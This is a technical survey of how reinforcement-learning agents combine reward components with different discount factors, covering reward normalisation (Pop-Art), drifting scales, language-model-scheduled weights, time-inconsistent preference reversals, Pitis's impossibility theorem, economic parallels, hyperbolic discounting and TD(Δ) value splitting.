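van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, reach a similar goal by rescaling the numbers that the network has to learn. Their method, Pop-Art, trains the network on (Y − μ)/σ, where Y is the original target and μ and σ are the running mean and standard deviation of the targets. To recover a prediction in the original units, it multiplies the network's output by σ and adds μ.

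When Pop-Art updates μ and σ, it also adjusts the network's last layer so that the predictions stay the same. For example, with μ = 10 and σ = 2, an output of 1.5 stands for a value of 13. If the statistics move to μ = 5 and σ = 4, the adjusted layer outputs 2, which still stands for 13. An aggregator that sums the recovered values is therefore unaffected, but one that sums the raw outputs receives values divided by their spread. A designer has to check whether the code passes on the recovered values or the raw outputs.

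Reward clipping, which Pop-Art was meant to replace, does change an agent's preferences. In Ms. Pac-Man, eating a ghost can bring up to 1,600 points, but clipping reduces this to 1, the same as for a pellet. When Pop-Art replaced clipping, the agent learned to hunt ghosts. In Time Pilot, the Pop-Art agent learned to shoot a mothership quickly for many points, but scored less overall than the clipped agent, which shot at anything that moved. van Hasselt and colleagues partly blame the discount factor of 0.99. It limited both agents to rewards within a dozen or so seconds, which was too short a horizon for the game once the rewards kept their true size.

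### Scales that drift during training

Most of these scales are computed from the agent's own experience, so they change as its behaviour changes. This is harmless when the scale applies only to errors, but when it applies to the terms the aggregator sums, the agent's explicit weights drift without the designer deciding to change them.

Dividing by the standard deviation of returns distorts the weight of rarely active components most. Suppose a robot receives a penalty of 1 for each collision, with γ = 0.99, and collides on 10% of steps at the start of training. If collisions are independent, the standard deviation of the penalty's returns is 2.1, so a collision counts for 0.47 after the division. Once the robot has learned to collide on only 0.1% of steps, the standard deviation is 0.22 and a collision counts for 4.5. Each remaining collision now counts more than nine times as much, which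 makes the robot more cautious and shrinks the standard deviation further. If the robot ends up standing still, rescaling may have raised the penalty's weight higher than anyone intended.

If the component stops producing reward altogether, its spread approaches zero and the division fails. Implementations therefore set a floor. Gymnasium adds a small positive constant to the variance, and *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018), which applies Pop-Art to agents that learn many tasks, keeps σ between 0.0001 and 1,000,000. When the scale is used to weight components, the floor also limits how much a reward can be inflated, but a floor of 0.0001 still allows a reward to count for 10,000 times its original size.

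Drift can also undo a change that the designer wanted, such as the agent gradually turning to its task as curiosity rewards fade. Suppose the spread of curiosity returns falls from 1 to 0.1 halfway through training, with no change in their mean. A scale that tracks only recent returns also falls to 0.1, which restores curiosity to full strength. A scale that averages over all of training is still about 0.7 at the end, which leaves curiosity at 14% of its original strength. The Baselines normaliser averages over all of training, which Schaul and colleagues prefer for its stability.

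The evidence on learning favors return-based scaling over Pop-Art in at least one case. In the game Asterix, the score counter resets at a million, which gives the agent a reward of −1,000,000. Pop-Art, which tracks recent targets, rescaled abruptly and its performance collapsed repeatedly, while return-based scaling stayed stable. But van Hasselt and colleagues have a good reason to track targets quickly. When a target is far larger than any before it, the scale can adapt before the network makes a damaging update. Return-based scaling handles this case separately, by using the current batch's scale whenever that is larger.

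Scaling by the measured errors themselves causes another problem. As a head becomes accurate, its errors shrink, and dividing by them magnifies the remaining noise. When Schaul and colleagues simulated a model learning to output zero, this repeatedly increased the error a thousandfold, and the model never settled. In a network with several heads, the magnified noise from an easy head also disturbs the others.

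When a component's rewards have a fixed meaning, as with collisions or food, it is safer to estimate its scale once from a reference policy and then freeze it. Gymnasium's normaliser has a switch that stops the updates. A fixed scale is harder to use for curiosity. *Scheduled Intrinsic Drive* reports that fixed multipliers between 0.001 and 1 worked poorly because the size of the curiosity reward changed during training. A designer who keeps a moving scale for curiosity should log it and recalculate the crossover delays whenever it changes substantially.

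Pîslar and colleagues avoid the problem by controlling how often the agent explores. Some of their agents switch to exploration when recent rewards differ from what the value head predicted. The size of this difference also drifts, so they continually adjust the switching threshold to keep the switching rate at a target, such as once per hundred steps. This method doesn't require a common unit for score and curiosity.

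### Letting a language model schedule the weights

In *Automated Hybrid Reward Scheduling via Large Language Models for Robotic Skill Learning*, Huang, Liang and colleagues (2025) change the explicit weights during training. Their simulated robots learn a separate value for each reward component, such as distance to a target or upright posture. Before training, a language model writes rules that calculate weights from the mean and variance of each component's returns. Every 100 training rounds, GPT-4o receives the recent returns and selects a rule. Each component's weight, which multiplies its advantages, is 0.5 plus the rule's output.

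Several of the rules do the opposite of normalisation. One gives each component a weight proportional to its mean return, added to a base of 0.5. In the permanent lives of the two drives, where A returns 10 and B returns 20, the resulting weights are 0.83 for A and 1.17 for B. B already benefits from its longer horizon, and the rule then weights it 40% more than A. At a sharpness setting of 1, a rule that uses exponentials of the returns would give B more than 99.99% of the calculated weight. Because the calculated weights in these rules add up to 1, the base keeps B's final weight to at most three times A's.

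Another rule divides the mean return by the variance. With independent noise, both grow at almost the same rate as the horizon lengthens, so this rule leaves the horizon's influence roughly unchanged. GPT-4o can therefore change how much a long horizon counts when it switches between rules, although it is prompted only to improve performance. Huang and colleagues use a single γ in their formulas and don't test unequal horizons.

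Across six robot tasks, the full system earned 6.5% more reward on average than PPO trained on the summed reward. The average gain fell to 4.3% without an extra reward component that the language model also wrote. Choosing rules at random did 1.6% worse than PPO on average, and letting the model set the weights directly did 1.9% worse, so the gain depended on choosing well among explicit rules.

This kind of weight schedule is meant to help a robot master some components before others. But the weights multiply the advantages, so at every stage the robot learns to pursue the current weighted sum. A designer can limit the schedule's lasting effect by returning to the intended fixed weights well before training ends and auditing the action gaps only afterward.

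## Checking whether the agent will keep to its plan

An agent with unequal discount factors can make a plan at one step and abandon it at the next, even when nothing unexpected happens. Checking single decisions won't reveal this, because each decision can look reasonable on its own. An agent is *time-consistent* if, when it reaches a later step, it still prefers what it planned for that step.

### The work-and-play example

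In one example, Pitis compares four plans for an agent that chooses between work and play at every step. Play earns 0.5 per step with γ = 0.5, and work earns 0.3 per step with γ = 0.9. Both explicit weights are 1, and no choice affects the options available later.

| Plan | Return from play | Return from work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play forever | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Work forever | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
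| Play once, then work forever | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work forever | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play once and then work forever. A *replanning agent*, which chooses again at every step using its original weights, therefore plays now and plans to work from the next step on. At the next step it faces the same four totals, so it plays again, and it ends up playing forever. This has the lowest total in the table. The only plans with lower totals start with work and later switch to play.

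An agent with value heads may never make an explicit plan, but it behaves in the same way. Suppose each head is trained by Q-learning, so its predictions assume that every later action will maximize its own component. The play head predicts 1.0 for playing and 0.5 for working, while the work head predicts 2.7 for playing and 3.0 for working. The totals at every step are 3.7 for playing and 3.5 for working, so the agent always plays. Work can earn three times the return of play, but the work head's action gap is only 0.3, compared with 0.5 for the play head.

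More accurate heads don't solve the problem. The total of 3.7 is too high, since no plan is worth more than 3.20. If the heads correctly predict that the agent will play forever, playing is worth 1.0 and working 0.8. If training starts from an agent that always works, playing is worth 3.2 and working 3.0. Playing is ahead by 0.2 in every case, because the choice affects only the current step. Summing advantages, as the random network distillation agent does, also puts playing ahead by 0.2.

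### What commitment changes

A *committed agent* carries out the plan it made at the start. In that plan, a reward t steps from the start has a weight of 0.5ᵗ if it comes from play and 0.9ᵗ if it comes from work. The weighted reward is higher for play at the first step (0.5 against 0.3), but higher for work at the second (0.27 against 0.25), and the gap widens at the third (0.24 against 0.13). The agent therefore plays once and then works forever.

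The animal with two drives shows the same pattern when it can move freely between meadow and burrow. The crossover delay between food (γ = 0.9) and safety (γ = 0.99) is 17 steps, so a committed animal grazes for 17 steps and then stays in the burrow. The table shows the totals at the first step.

| Agent | Work and play | Total | Food and safety | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replanning | Plays forever | 1.00 | Meadow forever | 10.0 |
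| Best rule that never changes | Works forever | 3.00 | Burrow forever | 20.0 |
| Committed | Plays once, then works | 3.20 | Meadow for 17 steps, then burrow | 25.2 |

The replanning and committed agents have the same rewards, discount factors and explicit weights, but the short-horizon component controls every step of the replanning agent, while the long-horizon component controls nearly every step of the committed one. A designer therefore can't tell from the horizons and weights alone which component will control an agent's behavior.

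Commitment doesn't always make a difference. If work earned 0.6 per step, both kinds of agent would always choose it. A replanning agent can also follow its long-horizon component when one action has lasting effects, because that action commits the agent. The animal does this when it has to choose one place for life.

When the long-horizon component is safety, the reversals are worrying because they make the agent less cautious. The animal prefers a step of shelter to a step of grazing while both are at least 17 steps away, but switches to grazing as they get closer. A test that offers only distant choices would therefore make the animal look more cautious than it is.

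An agent that predicts its own reversals has a reason to restrict its later choices. Suppose the agent in the work-and-play example can play now and lock itself into working from the next step on, for a total of 3.20. If its heads correctly predict that it will otherwise play forever, the lock raises its total from 1.00 to 3.20, so the agent would give up as much as 2.2 in reward for the lock. If its heads instead plan as if each component will be in control, the agent compares 3.20 with the mistaken total of 3.7 and refuses the lock, even if it would have to give up no reward for it.

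### Why the longest horizon takes over

Both committed agents above settle into a fixed rule that favors the component with the larger γ. Feinberg and Shwartz's *Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Criteria* shows that finite problems have an optimal plan that eventually stops changing, as these agents' plans do. Carmon and Shwartz (2008), in *Eventually-stationary policies for Markov decision models with non-constant discounting*, extend the proof and give a formula that bounds how long the plan can keep changing.

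Let component 1 have the largest discount factor, γ₁. Let ε₁ be the smallest amount that component 1 can lose through one wrong action, judged by its own return alone. Let Rₖ be the range of returns available to each other component k, from the worst policy to the best, with the explicit weight included. From the starting point, a wrong action at step n costs component 1 at least γ₁ⁿε₁, and the other components together can gain at most the sum of γₖⁿRₖ. Component 1 therefore decides every choice on which it isn't indifferent once

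ε₁ > Σₖ (γₖ/γ₁)ⁿ Rₖ

Each ratio γₖ/γ₁ is below 1, so the right side shrinks toward zero and the condition holds from some step on. In the work-and-play example, ε₁ is 0.3 and play's range is 1, which guarantees that work determines the agent's choices from n = 3. For the animal, ε₁ is 0.2 and food's range is 10, so the formula gives n = 42. The actual changes come earlier, at n = 1 for work and play and n = 17 for the animal, because the formula allows for the worst case.

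When several actions have equal value under component 1, the agent chooses among them using the component with the next-largest discount factor, and so on down the list, as Carmon (2007) explains in *Markov Decision Processes with General Discount Functions*. A short-horizon component eventually affects the agent's choice only by breaking ties.

The takeover may come too late to matter in practice. If one action is only slightly worse than another for component 1, ε₁ is tiny, and the number of steps before the takeover grows without limit as ε₁ approaches zero. Carmon also notes that ε₁ can be exactly zero when there are infinitely many states or actions, as there could be for a robot that chooses motor torques on a continuous scale. In that case, the argument can't be used to find a step at which the plan settles. The argument also depends on how the discounting works. Carmon and Shwartz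 construct a problem in which rewards count double at every sixth step, and no optimal plan for it ever settles into a fixed rule.

Most trained agents apply the same rule at every step, which can leave them short of the optimum by a fixed margin. Feinberg and Shwartz showed that randomizing the rule doesn't always remove this shortfall. In the work-and-play example, an agent that plays with probability p at every step has an expected total of p × 1.00 + (1 − p) × 3.00. This is at most 3.00, which is 0.20 below the optimum. For the animal, the shortfall is at least 5.2. To avoid these shortfalls, the agent has to know how many steps have passed since the start.

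Instead of choosing a large γ for the long-term component, a designer might maximise its average reward per step. Feinberg and Shwartz warn that a sum of discounted and average rewards may have no optimal policy. If work were valued by its long-run average reward, the agent could play for any finite number of steps before working and the average would still be 0.3. Each extra step of play would raise the total slightly, so a longer finite delay would always be better. But if the agent never stopped playing, its average reward from work would be zero.

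### Pitis's impossibility theorem

A more sophisticated aggregator might seem able to combine unequal horizons without reversals. Pitis proves that none can if it has to satisfy four conditions:

- The preferences of each component and of the whole agent are coherent enough for expected values to represent them, including preferences between gambles.
- The components and the whole agent are time-consistent.
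- If every component is indifferent between two prospects, so is the agent.
- The aggregator works for any set of components, including conflicting ones with different discount factors, and every component can make a difference.

There is also an unstated assumption that the agent's preferences in a given state don't depend on how it got there.

These conditions are weak by the standards of reinforcement learning. Pitis points out that the usual model with a single reward makes stronger assumptions than the first two conditions. The third doesn't require the agent to do what all its components prefer. It allows a component to count negatively, which is useful if the agent combines the preferences of several people and one of them is a sociopath.

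The first and third conditions imply that the agent's value is a weighted sum of the components' values with constant weights, a result that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. An aggregator that isn't a weighted sum, such as one that always follows the worst-off component, breaks one of these two conditions. The first and second conditions imply that every value, including the whole agent's, equals an immediate reward plus a discount factor times the value of what follows. The agent must therefore have its own discount factor, γ_Σ.

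The contradiction comes from comparing plans that give one component the same return. Starting at the next step, the agent either plays once and then works forever, or works once and then plays forever. Play's return is 0.5 under both plans, while work's return is 2.7 under the first and 0.3 under the second, so the total returns differ by 2.4, all of it from work. Seen from the current step, with the same action now in both cases, the difference is 0.9 × 2.4 = 2.16, so the agent's own discount factor must be 0.9.

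A second pair of plans contradicts the discount factor of 0.9 found from the first pair. In one plan, the agent plays, works once and then plays forever. The other is a gamble with a 90% chance of working once and then playing forever, and a 10% chance of playing forever from the start. Work's return is 0.27 in both, while play's return is 0.75 in the first and 0.55 in the gamble. This difference of 0.20 shrinks to 0.10 when seen from one step earlier, so the agent's discount factor would have to be 0.5. The same reasoning applies to any two components, so the conditions can hold only if all the discount factors are equal.

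Pitis allows that a designer might avoid this problem if there were an objectively correct rate at which to discount the future. The designer could then impose that rate on every component, whatever its own time preference. The earlier arguments for a common γ don't show that such a rate exists.

### Weights that change with time

The practical way out is to let the agent's preferences depend on its history. Pitis proves that the agent can satisfy all the conditions if each component's weight is multiplied by its own discount factor after every step. This is how the committed agent weights rewards. The agent stores one extra number yᵢ for each component, starting at 1, and updates it after each step:

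yᵢ ← yᵢ γᵢ / γ_Σ

At each step, component i then has a weight of wᵢyᵢ. If γ_Σ is 0.9 in the work-and-play example, work's factor stays at 1, and play's falls to 0.56 after one step and 0.31 after two. At the second step, the action gaps are 0.28 for play and 0.30 for work, so the agent works as planned.

A step counter would be enough if every discount factor were constant. The separate factors are useful when γ depends on the state or action, because the weights then depend on the path the agent took. Adding the full history to the state would also work, but the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length.

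Standard agents don't track such factors. In *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, Pitis notes that typical agents' preferences ignore time and history by design. A network with memory can represent the history, but the aggregator may still apply the original weights at every step, so the designer has to put the factors into the aggregator for the agent to keep to its plan. Heads that predict the agent's own behaviour also need the factors as inputs, because its later actions depend on them.

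Under this solution, the agent's preferences at the first step determine what it does at every later step. At step 100, an agent that restarted its discount weights would gain 0.2 by playing once before returning to work. The same is true at every other step, but the committed agent plays only at the first. Pitis considers this a strong argument against using time consistency to settle a long plan, because preferences change and later decision-makers shouldn't be bound by their predecessors' preferences.

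Giving the agent's preferences at every moment some weight from the outset doesn't help much. If there are infinitely many moments, and a plan's value as judged at each one is bounded, the preferences at some finite group of early moments still determine the plan. The designer could instead choose the single unchanging rule with the highest average value over time, which here is to work forever. But then the agent misses an improvement, because playing once at the start would raise the value at the first moment from 3.00 to 3.20 and leave the value at later moments at 3.00.

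In a deployed agent, the first moment is the last time the factors were set to 1, so restarting the agent may return control to its short-horizon component. If the agent in the work-and-play example restarted after every step, it would play forever, like a replanning agent. Someone who can restart the agent can change its priorities without changing its rewards or weights, so the designer should decide whether restarting resets the factors.

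The second problem is that the conditions determine only the ratios between the components' weights, not γ_Σ. Pitis suggests options such as using the largest individual discount factor or keeping the sum of the weights at 1, but regards the choice as an unanswered question about values. The choice does not affect which plan a fully committed agent prefers, because γ_Σ rescales every weight equally, but it does matter if the agent gradually returns to its original weights.

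### Forgetting old weights gradually

Pitis proposes two compromises between full commitment and constant replanning. The simpler one resets the factors to 1 every N steps. In the work-and-play example, the agent then plays once every N steps. The plan is worth 3.04 at each reset if resets come every ten steps, slightly more than working forever, but only 2.78 if they come every five. It beats working forever only when resets are at least nine steps apart.

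The other compromise, *historical discounting*, replaces the sudden reset with gradual forgetting. After each step, the new weight is a mixture of the committed weight and the original one:

new weight = η × (old weight × γᵢ / γ_Σ) + (1 − η) × original weight

At η = 1 the agent is fully committed, and at η = 0 it replans with its original weights at every step. In the basic example with γ_Σ = 0.9, an agent with η above 0.9 plays once and then works forever. Between 0.6 and 0.9 it plays at least twice before it settles on work, and at 0.6 or below it never stops playing.

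These thresholds depend on the overall discount factor, γ_Σ. If γ_Σ is 1 instead of 0.9, the agent stops playing only if η is above 0.67. At η = 0.65, for example, the agent plays three times and then works forever if γ_Σ is 0.9, but plays forever if γ_Σ is 1. A designer who uses historical discounting therefore has to choose γ_Σ deliberately and not treat it as a harmless scaling constant.

Pitis illustrates the method with a version of the example in which preferences change. The agent enjoys constant play at first, but over the first ten steps it comes to prefer occasional play. Under this later preference, the discount factor is 0.9 and playing brings a reward only if the agent hasn't played recently. The last column of the table gives each plan's value at the first step.

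| η | Best plan | Value at the first step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Play for 5 steps, then once every 10 steps | 2.635 |
| 0.30 | Play for 5 steps, then once every 10 steps | 2.635 |
| 0.50 | Play for 3 steps, then once every 10 steps | 2.932 |
| 0.90 | Play once, work for 14 steps, then play once every 10 steps | 3.105 |
| 0.95 | Play once, work for 23 steps, then play once every 10 steps | 3.163 |
| 0.98 | Play once, work for 50 steps, then play once every 10 steps | 3.198 |
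| 1.00 | Play once, then work forever | 3.200 |

At η = 0.90, the agent's plan keeps 97% of the value it would have under full commitment, judged by the agent's preferences at the first moment, and the agent still adapts to its later preferences. The loss is small because the first moment's preferences heavily discount the steps at which the agent departs from them. With longer horizons, a designer would need an η closer to 1 to protect the original plan as well. Pitis calculated these plans for a problem with a single state and didn't train any agents, so it isn't clear how well an agent could learn while its weights keep changing.

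### The same problem in economics

Economists had studied mixed discount rates long before these results. In *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, Weitzman (1998) asked how to value projects whose effects last for centuries, such as action on climate change, when nobody knows what the interest rate will be. He argued for averaging the discount factors for the possible rates, not the rates themselves.

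Suppose the discount rate will be either 1% or 5% a year, with equal probability. A dollar in 100 years is worth 37 cents now at the lower rate and less than 1 cent at the higher one, so its average present value is about 19 cents. Discounting at the average rate of 3% would give only 5 cents. The high-rate scenario contributes almost nothing to the average, so the effective rate for comparing year 100 with year 101 has fallen to 1.07%. Weitzman proved that the effective rate eventually falls to the lowest possible rate. By the same arithmetic, the component with the largest γ dominates the agent's valuation of the distant future.

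A seemingly equivalent way of handling the uncertainty appeared to give the opposite result, and this conflict became known as the Weitzman–Gollier puzzle. *How Should the Distant Future be Discounted When Discount Rates are Uncertain?* (Gollier and Weitzman, 2010) reports that the puzzle disappears when people plan their consumption optimally, and that the long-run rate still declines toward its lowest possible value. However, that rate is an average over scenarios, only one of which will turn out to be true, whereas an agent's value components all remain in place and continue to disagree as the agent learns more.

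Groups of people are a closer parallel. Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, imagine a household in which Constantine has a discount factor of 0.5 and Patience has one of 0.8. They choose the option with the higher combined value. Ten units of enjoyment today are worth 10 to each of them, or 20 in total, and 15 units tomorrow are worth 15 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 19.5, so they take the ten. If both options are a day later, the totals are 13 and 13.35, so they plan to wait for the 15, but when the day comes they take the ten.

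The couple discounts the first day of delay by a factor of 0.65, the average of their two discount factors. For later days the factor rises toward 0.8, because Constantine's part of the total shrinks faster than the other partner's. Jackson and Yariv show that any weighted sum of different discount factors produces this bias toward the present, and they apply the result both to groups of people and to one person with several motives. The pattern can resemble hyperbolic discounting.

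The published version, *Collective Dynamic Choice* (2015), states that any efficient way of combining different time preferences is time-inconsistent unless one member is a dictator. Voting doesn't solve this, because any voting method without a dictator leads to intransitive choices, in which the group can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. For *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab* (2014), Jackson and Yariv asked people to choose on behalf of groups whose members had different discount factors. Three quarters of the participants showed a bias toward the present, and fewer than 2% were time-consistent by the paper's definition.

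Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, dispute the claim that inconsistency is unavoidable. They separate three properties that the earlier work had combined:

- *Time consistency* means that tomorrow's preferences between plans match today's preferences for tomorrow.
- *Time invariance* means that the group ranks future plans in the same way whatever the date.
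- *Stationarity* means that delaying two options equally, behind the same first step, doesn't change which one the group prefers today.

Any two of these properties imply the third. A group with different discount factors that gives weight to more than one member can't be stationary, so it must lack time consistency or time invariance. Jackson and Yariv had assumed time invariance. Without that assumption, the group can be time-consistent if it multiplies each member's weight by that member's discount factor in every period. Pitis derived the same rule for artificial agents five years later. A replanning agent is time-invariant, and a committed agent is time-consistent.

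Millner and Heal use two examples to argue that the right choice depends on who is affected. In the first, 60-year-old twins inherit a fortune, and a planner gives each of them half. Ada is impatient and spends her share quickly, while Bertha saves. A time-invariant planner who returns ten years later disregards the fact that Ada has already had her share and gives her some of Bertha's savings. Most people would probably find this unfair and want the planner to keep to the original division.

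In the second example, a country decides in each generation how much oil to extract. Past generations can no longer take part, so it is more realistic to expect each generation to make a new decision based on its own members' views. Millner and Heal are describing how such decisions are made and don't claim that the process is fair to later generations.

Most agents with several value components are more like the twins, because the same components are present throughout. The short-horizon component has already received its early rewards, and a replanning agent ignores this at every step. A designer who cares about the total over a whole task therefore has a reason to prefer commitment. A household robot that passes from one owner to the next is closer to the oil example, because the new owner has little reason to accept weights that have been shrinking since the previous owner switched it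 on.

In *Collective choice with heterogeneous time preferences*, Pakhnin (2023) recommends describing a decision-maker by a sequence of value functions, one for each date. A list of an artificial agent's discount factors and weights is therefore incomplete unless it includes how the weights change over time.

### Testing for reversals

Millner and Heal also criticise the laboratory evidence. Participants chose between payments such as 105 now and 160 one period later, and then between the same payments with both delayed by one period. They didn't choose again when the later date arrived. The experiment therefore showed that their preferences weren't stationary, but it couldn't show whether they would have kept to a plan. To test time consistency, an experimenter has to offer two plans with the same first step, carry out that step and then let participants choose again between the remaining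 parts.

The delay test takes less work than the full test, and it is enough for an agent known to use the same heads and weights at every step. Such an agent is time-invariant, so if delaying two options equally changes its preference, it can't be time-consistent. An agent with memory, a step counter or changing weights needs the full test, because it may fail the delay test and still keep to its plans.

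In the full test, the tester should rule out ordinary reasons for changing a plan by turning off learning and random exploration and making sure the first step gives the agent no new information about the options. Delays just above the crossover delay are the most informative, since one step can then reverse the choice. For the animal choosing between a step of grazing and a step of shelter, the tester would offer the choice 17 steps ahead and again 16 steps ahead. A replanning animal picks shelter the first time and grazing the second.

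If the agent reverses its choices, the designer still has to find out how much value it loses as a result. In a small simulated task, the designer can compute the best committed plan and the best unchanging rule, then use the weights from the first step to compare both with what the agent does. An agent that scores below the best unchanging rule, as the replanning agent does in both examples, would do better to follow that rule, even without a step counter or any extra factors.

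## Learning several horizons of one reward and mixing them

An agent can also learn several value heads for the same reward, each with its own discount factor. Choosing the explicit weights that combine these heads then amounts to choosing a discount curve.

### Mixing weights as a discount curve

Suppose two heads predict the same reward under the same policy, one with γ = 0.5 and the other with γ = 0.9, and the aggregator averages them. A reward t steps away then counts (0.5ᵗ + 0.9ᵗ)/2 of its size. More generally, a weighted sum of such heads is the value of the reward under the curve

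d(t) = Σᵢ wᵢ γᵢᵗ

The table compares this average with a single discount factor and with a hyperbolic curve, which the next part derives.

| Delay in steps | Average of γ = 0.5 and γ = 0.9 | Single γ = 0.833 | Hyperbolic, 1/(1 + t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| 30 | 0.021 | 0.004 | 0.032 |

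The curve is steep at first and flatter later, like that of Jackson and Yariv's couple, because the discount factor per step rises from 0.70 toward 0.9. An agent that restarts the curve at every step is prone to the same preference reversals.

The single discount factor of 0.833 has an effective horizon of six steps, the average of the two heads' horizons of 2 and 10. The mixture gives less weight than this single factor to rewards one to eight steps away and more to later ones. Equal mixing weights also don't give the two heads equal influence, since the 0.9 head supplies more than 99% of the total weight at a delay of ten steps. Because both heads predict the same reward, a designer can see this influence by plotting one curve, which isn't possible when the components have different rewards.

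The formula requires every head to predict values under the same policy. Egocentric Q-learning heads don't, so their curve is only an approximation.

### Hyperbolic discounting

In *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019) cite experiments in which people, monkeys, rats and pigeons discount a reward after a delay of t by roughly 1/(1 + kt). A larger k means steeper discounting, and a reward loses half its value at a delay of 1/k. In one of their examples, a stranger offers $1 million today or $1.1 million tomorrow. With k = 0.2 per day, a person would take the money today, but would wait the extra day if both payments were pushed back by more than five days.

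A hyperbolic curve is a mixture of infinitely many exponential ones. For k = 1, the mixture gives equal weight to every discount factor between 0 and 1. The general case replaces each γ with γᵏ:

∫₀¹ γᵏᵗ dγ = [γᵏᵗ⁺¹ / (kt + 1)]₀¹ = 1/(1 + kt)

Fedus and colleagues also derive an equivalent form that keeps the heads' discount factors unchanged and weights each head by w(γ) = (1/k) γ^(1/k − 1). At k = 0.05, where a reward 20 steps away is worth half as much as an immediate one, half the weight falls on discount factors above 0.966 and 18% on those above 0.99.

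A hyperbolic curve has no effective horizon, because its total weight grows without limit. At k = 0.05, a reward of 1 per step is worth about 36 over 100 steps, 79 over 1,000 and 125 over 10,000. Fedus and colleagues therefore consider only tasks that end.

In 1998, the biologist Peter Sozou gave a reason for discounting this way, which Fedus and colleagues adapt to reinforcement learning. A single discount factor suits an agent that faces a known, constant risk of dying at each step. If the agent doesn't know the risk, it has to average across all possible risks to find its chance of surviving to collect a reward t steps away. When the risk rate follows an exponential distribution with mean k, this average is 1/(1 + kt).

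Under this interpretation, survival is evidence that the risk is low. After surviving s steps, the agent should reduce k to k/(1 + ks), so a k of 0.05 falls to 0.025 after 20 steps. An agent that makes this update keeps to its plan, because the new discount curve matches the later part of the old one. Using the original k at every step ignores the evidence from the agent's survival.

### Approximating the curve with a few heads

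No agent can learn infinitely many heads, so Fedus and colleagues choose a limited set of discount factors, mostly high ones, and replace the integral with a sum:

Q(s, a) ≈ Σᵢ (γᵢ₊₁ − γᵢ) w(γᵢ) Q_γᵢ(s, a)

All the heads share one network, and each adds only a small final layer. Fedus and colleagues also cap the largest discount factor, because learning can become unstable as γ approaches 1. The cap makes the tail of the curve exponential again. With k = 0.05 and a cap of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away would get 6% of the weight of an immediate one instead of 17%, even if the integral were computed exactly. For distant rewards, the longest horizon in the set therefore matters more than the formula for the weights.

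They first tested the method in Pathworld, where an agent's only decision is which path to follow. Path number i is i² steps long and ends in a reward of i. At test time, each episode has its own hidden risk of death per step, drawn from an exponential distribution with k = 0.05. The mixture estimated the paths' values with a mean squared error of 0.002, compared with 0.57 to 2.81 for single discount factors.

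This advantage depends on knowing the distribution of risks. When the agent assumed a k of 0.025, half the true value, its error rose to 0.81, higher than that of the best single discount factor. When the risks came from a uniform distribution with the same mean, the mixture's error was 0.235, compared with 0.266 for γ = 0.975. Even in the first test, γ = 0.975 led the agent to the best path, so the mixture's better estimates would not have changed that decision. They would matter if the best path were closed or if the agent had to compare other pairs of paths.

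### Many horizons as a side task

Fedus and colleagues then added the method to Rainbow, an Atari agent that combines several improvements to Q-learning. The hyperbolic agent beat the original on 14 of 19 randomly chosen games, with three seeds per game. But it differed from the original in two ways. It learned values for many horizons, and it acted on a hyperbolic mixture of those values.

As a control, another agent learned all the horizons but chose its actions with a single fixed discount factor. It did nearly as well as the hyperbolic agent, with no significant difference between them. The improvement therefore seems to come from learning the extra predictions, which give the shared network more training signal, rather than from choosing actions with hyperbolic discounting. This is plausible because Atari games have little of the uncertain risk that would justify a hyperbolic discount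 curve.

The benefit depended on the rest of the learning system. Learning many horizons helped a simpler agent called C51 on nine of ten games. In Rainbow, it worked poorly with prioritised replay, which trains the network more often on experiences that produced large errors. Fedus and colleagues set the priorities by averaging all the heads' errors, and this version hurt performance on four of ten games. Early results were better when they used only the error of the head with the largest γ. The heads' errors may also need rescaling, as they did in Schaul and colleagues' ten-headed agent.

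A designer can use this side task without changing the agent's preferences. As long as the agent uses only one head to choose its actions, the other heads have no explicit weight in the choice, and the agent discounts rewards by that head's curve.

### Splitting one value into differences

A long-horizon value includes everything that a shorter-horizon value counts. *Separating value functions across time-scales* (Romoff, Henderson and colleagues, 2019) uses this to split one value into parts that an agent can learn separately. Its method, TD(Δ), builds on temporal-difference (TD) learning, the usual way of training a value head on its one-step errors.

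The first part, W₀, is the ordinary value for the smallest discount factor. Each later part is the difference between the values for two successive discount factors:

W_z = V_z − V_{z−1}

The parts up to W_z sum to V_z because the intermediate values cancel. With a reward of 1 per step and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.99, the two values are 10 and 100, so the parts are 10 and 90.

Each part has its own update. Both V_z and V_{z−1} count the immediate reward in full, so it drops out of the difference, leaving

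W_z(s) = E[(γ_z − γ_{z−1}) V_{z−1}(s′) + γ_z W_z(s′)]

where s′ is the next state and E is the average over what may happen. In the example, the right side is 0.09 × 10 + 0.99 × 90 = 90, as it should be. The shorter-horizon value takes the place of the reward, so each part builds on the ones before it.

The second part gives a reward t steps away a weight of 0.99ᵗ − 0.9ᵗ, which is zero for an immediate reward and peaks at 0.71 at about 25 steps. The first part therefore deals mostly with the next few steps, and the second contributes more than the first for rewards eight or more steps away.

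Romoff and colleagues prove that TD(Δ) can produce exactly the same estimates as ordinary TD learning. The proof assumes that values are linear in the features of the state, the parts' starting values add up to the ordinary one, all parts learn at the same rate, and each uses a matching setting for how far its updates look ahead. The method is useful when these settings differ. Short-horizon parts can learn faster and use shorter stretches of experience, which reduces noise but may introduce bias. They report improvements in Atari games with frequent rewards, with each effective horizon twice as long as the one before.

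In their Atari agents, the policy acts on the plain sum of the parts, so its discount factor is the largest in the sequence and the split carries no hidden weight. That changes if someone reweights the parts. With weights a₀ and a₁, the total is

a₀W₀ + a₁W₁ = (a₀ − a₁)V₀ + a₁V₁

Halving the weight of the second part gives an equal mixture of the two values, with a total of 55 instead of 100. Normalising both parts to the same typical size would multiply the first by 1/10 and the second by 1/90, giving a curve with 89% of its weight on γ = 0.9 and 11% on γ = 0.99.

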